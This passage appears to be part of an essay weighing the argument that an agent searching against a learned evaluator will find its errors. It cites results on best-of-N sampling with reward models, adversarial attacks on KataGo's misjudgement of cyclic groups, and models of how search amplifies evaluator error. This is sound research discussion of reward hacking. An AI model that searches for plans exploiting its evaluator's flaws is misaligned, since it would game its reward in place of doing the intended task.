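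The results also show that searching against a learned evaluator can work well. Search made the robot agent MR.Q worse on the Gym tasks until Chang and colleagues switched to using the lowest of ten value estimates. With the larger reward models, best-of-8,192 clearly beat a single sample on school mathematics. These successes don't refute Turner's conclusion, which concerns far more capable agents, but they are evidence against the view that every search over learned scores is self-defeating.

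KataGo is the closest test of the fourth premise. Its evaluator supports superhuman play, yet newly trained attackers still won most of their games after each attempted repair. Serious errors can therefore survive determined efforts to remove them. But the attackers learned from real game results, which an agent searching for high ratings wouldn't have, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an agent's own search would find such errors.

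More capable agents will probably have better evaluators as well as stronger searches, and how much a better evaluator helps depends on the type of error. In Dalal and colleagues' model, where errors are independent and normally distributed, a search might need only about 8 candidates before a wrong one typically scores as high as the correct one, and halving the size of the errors can raise that number to almost 3,000. If the danger comes from rare, useless plans with top ratings, making them half as common only doubles the number of random plans an agent can compare at the same risk. KataGo's misjudgement of cyclic groups looks more like the second case.
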